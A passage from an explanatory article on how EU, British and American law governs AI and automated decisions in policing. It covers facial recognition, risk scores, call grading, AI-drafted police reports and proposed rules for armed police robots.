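Predicting reoffending was the only use of AI that every group that rated it found unacceptable. Participants objected to the idea itself as well as to the biased data behind it. Some suggested asking instead what would help the person not to reoffend. Participants accepted facial recognition for serious crimes but not for minor ones such as cannabis use. Across the 13 uses, they were more comfortable with tools that gave an officer information than with tools that might in effect decide for her.

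Conditions like these can be hard to meet. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused live facial recognition because a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for black people.

The workshop did not measure public opinion. Most participants came through networks connected to the police's own plan for reducing racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police were missing. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their findings as community support for any technology would be a misuse. The ratings are more useful as a list of objections that a force should be able to answer before it buys a technology.

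### European rules

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers how police use personal data. Under Article 11, member states must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect that person. A national law can authorise exceptions, but it must at least give the person the right to human intervention.

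The directive does not define "solely". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on similar wording in the general data protection rules. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If courts read Article 11 the same way, a risk score that officers almost always followed could count as an automated decision even though an officer signed the form.

The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for particular systems. It classes many police tools as high-risk, including lie detectors, programs that assess the risk of reoffending, and software that grades emergency calls. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

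- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

These requirements cover what an overseer is able to do, but an overseer who can reverse an output may never do so. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when someone understands a system well enough, and that testing for these things will be complex. Human checks often fail, so a regulator who only confirmed that a stop button existed would learn very little about whether the oversight works.

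When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. But it lets EU or national law exempt the police where two checks would be disproportionate, so a country can remove the safeguard in cases where a mistake could lead to an arrest.

Another rule applies when police search recorded images for a face. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on such a match, and may not search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They also need approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose decisions the courts can review, according to *Deployer obligations* by the Austrian regulator RTR. They do not need this approval to first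 identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exception would probably have covered the search that wrongly identified Angela Lipps, although police would still have needed other evidence to arrest her.

None of these high-risk duties applies to the police yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, lists law enforcement among the uses for which the deadline is now 2 December 2027.

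The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025. One covers software that predicts, solely by profiling a person or assessing his personality, whether he will commit a crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, about a year later no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans. The ban on prediction doesn't cover tools that help a person assess someone whom verifiable facts already link to a crime, so police could still use such a tool on a man they had caught with stolen goods.

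The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban police use, despite weak evidence that faces reveal feelings, but classes it as high-risk. Outside those exceptions, a police force therefore could not use such software to monitor its own officers' emotions, but it could use it on a driver.

### British rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed when British police can make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone. Previously, they could do so only if a law required or authorised it. Now they can do so if they tell the person about the decision, let that person comment on and contest it, and provide access to human intervention. Police may omit these steps for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

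The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, which includes health, ethnic origin, and faces used to identify people. A machine that decided from the driver's blood sugar that he must not drive would need his explicit consent or a law that allowed it.

A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not specify how much time, information or independence makes involvement meaningful. It requires people to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and lets a minister make regulations about which cases qualify. This makes the law flexible, but a government could use the power to count a very light check as meaningful involvement.

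Under the police chiefs' 2023 covenant, AI may support human judgement but not replace it. The covenant is a commitment, not a law, and it does not specify when support becomes replacement. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether forces follow it. Jorgensen and colleagues found that, as of 2025, British forces had published only two entries under the government's standard for disclosing algorithms, and that forces do not have to use the standard.

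Older laws draw a clearer line because they give police powers to a constable. A driver must stop when a constable in uniform tells him to, and a constable needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before she searches someone. In *O'Hara*, a 1997 case about an arrest, the House of Lords held that the suspicion must be in the arresting officer's own mind. She may base it on what others tell her, but an order from a superior isn't enough. By the same reasoning, a camera alert could give her grounds to suspect a driver, but a computer's instruction to arrest him could not replace her own suspicion.

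### American state rules

American states have mostly regulated what happens to AI output once it becomes evidence. Utah requires a police report written with generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and the author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California also requires the officer to sign that the facts are true. The force must keep the first AI draft and a record of which footage the program used.

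Neither state specifies how an officer must check a draft. She could watch the whole recording again or read the text once at the end of her shift, and her signature would look the same. That could make her a moral crumple zone, since she answers for sentences she didn't write and may not have had time to check. California's rule about drafts reduces the problem, because a defence lawyer may be able to compare the draft with the final report and see what the officer corrected. If officers made no corrections in 500 reports, a court might question how carefully they had read the drafts.

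Maryland and Washington do not let police use a facial recognition match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion needed for an arrest. Maryland requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. An officer's own comparison of the photographs shouldn't count as independent evidence, and a line-up may add little, because the resemblance that produced a false match can also mislead a witness. After a wrongful arrest, Detroit's police agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match followed by a photo line-up.

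Washington also requires "meaningful human review" of face recognition when it leads to decisions with legal effects, and defines the reviewers as trained people with authority to change the decision. This is clearer than the British Act, but it doesn't require that reviewers have enough time or evidence. A trained operator with that authority could still be unable to catch a mistake if given only ten seconds and two blurred pictures.

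### Where the line falls for five decisions

| Decision | European Union | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | No person needed for a routine look-up, but police need more than a face match to take adverse legal action | No person needed for a routine look-up |
| Grading emergency calls | Human oversight from December 2027 | No specific legal requirement for a person |
| Stopping a driver | A person, unless national law authorises automation | A constable in uniform |
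| Using force | National law on force, within human rights limits | A person, whose force must be reasonable |
| Diverting an offender | A person, unless national law authorises automation | For a conditional caution, a prosecutor or an authorised person such as a constable |

The rules are strictest for decisions that change someone's legal position, but mistakes in other decisions can also do serious harm. If software grades the woman's call about the drifting car as low priority, police may not send a patrol, and the driver could die without anyone having made a legal decision about him. The grade might count as a decision that significantly affects him, but neither the directive nor the British Act makes this clear. People should therefore oversee call-grading software well before 2027, at least for calls it grades as low priority.

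A records search can also do harm before the law requires anyone to make a judgement. The registered keeper's name is harmless, but a false label such as "stolen" affects how the officer approaches the car.

Diversion is easier to reconcile with all three objections to machines because nobody has to decide in seconds. For a conditional caution, the offender must admit the offence and someone must explain the conditions to him, so the process includes a conversation. Durham's police once used a model called HART to sort arrested people by their risk of reoffending, and offered those in the middle group a programme instead of prosecution. Under the workshop's alternative, software would suggest which help has worked for people in similar circumstances. The officer would discuss the suggestion with the arrested person before deciding, so although she could still be wrong, he would have a chance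 to tell her why.

The use of force leaves the least room for review afterwards. British law allows a person to use reasonable force to prevent crime or make an arrest. When police steer a robot, that person is the operator. The law would be hard to apply to a robot that decided for itself, because courts would have to ask what the robot honestly believed about the situation, and it is not clear what that would mean for a machine.

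### Armed police robots

Isaacs and colleagues would rule out police weapons that choose their own targets, because a malfunction could kill innocent people and because American law already makes it hard to hold police to account. Qualified immunity would make that even harder, since a right is less likely to be clearly established when no court has ruled on a similar case.

They also see a strong case against arming remotely controlled robots at all, partly because operators may find it easier to hurt someone they see on a screen. In 2022, San Francisco approved the use of robots that could kill, then reversed the decision within days because of public opposition. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers have pledged not to arm their general-purpose machines, but the pledge binds only those companies, and police can arm robots themselves, as they did in Dallas with a bomb-disposal robot.

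If a legislature allowed armed robots anyway, Isaacs and colleagues would impose stricter rules than officers face:

- The operator must try to calm the situation first.
- Legislators should consider allowing robot force only where it would replace deadly force with something less dangerous.
- The weapon stays locked until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that it complies with the guidelines.
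- Independent reviewers examine every use, and publish what they find.

The lock gives people much more control than a button that stops a machine after it has begun to act. The delay also matters less than it would for an officer at the scene, because the operator is safe and can often wait. But two people then share the decision, so the rules should specify what each is responsible for. The operator might be responsible for describing the scene accurately, and the supervisor for judging that force was necessary.

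Lawmakers could also extend existing police rules to robots, but Isaacs and colleagues warn against copying them all. Limits that protect the public, such as needing a good reason to stop someone, should apply to robots, while powers that protect officers often should not. American police may pat down a person they have stopped if they suspect that he is armed, because he might attack them. A robot with a distant operator doesn't need that protection. The police also don't have the same reason to shoot a man who shoots at a robot as they do to shoot one who shoots at an officer.

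Much of what could justify force against the silent driver would disappear in the same way. The officer beside his car can't see his hands well and has to consider that he may be holding a gun. A robot in her place could wait while the operator asked to see his hands, and nobody would need to hurt him out of fear. The robot might still have to take his keys before he drove into someone, or break the window if he slumped against the door.
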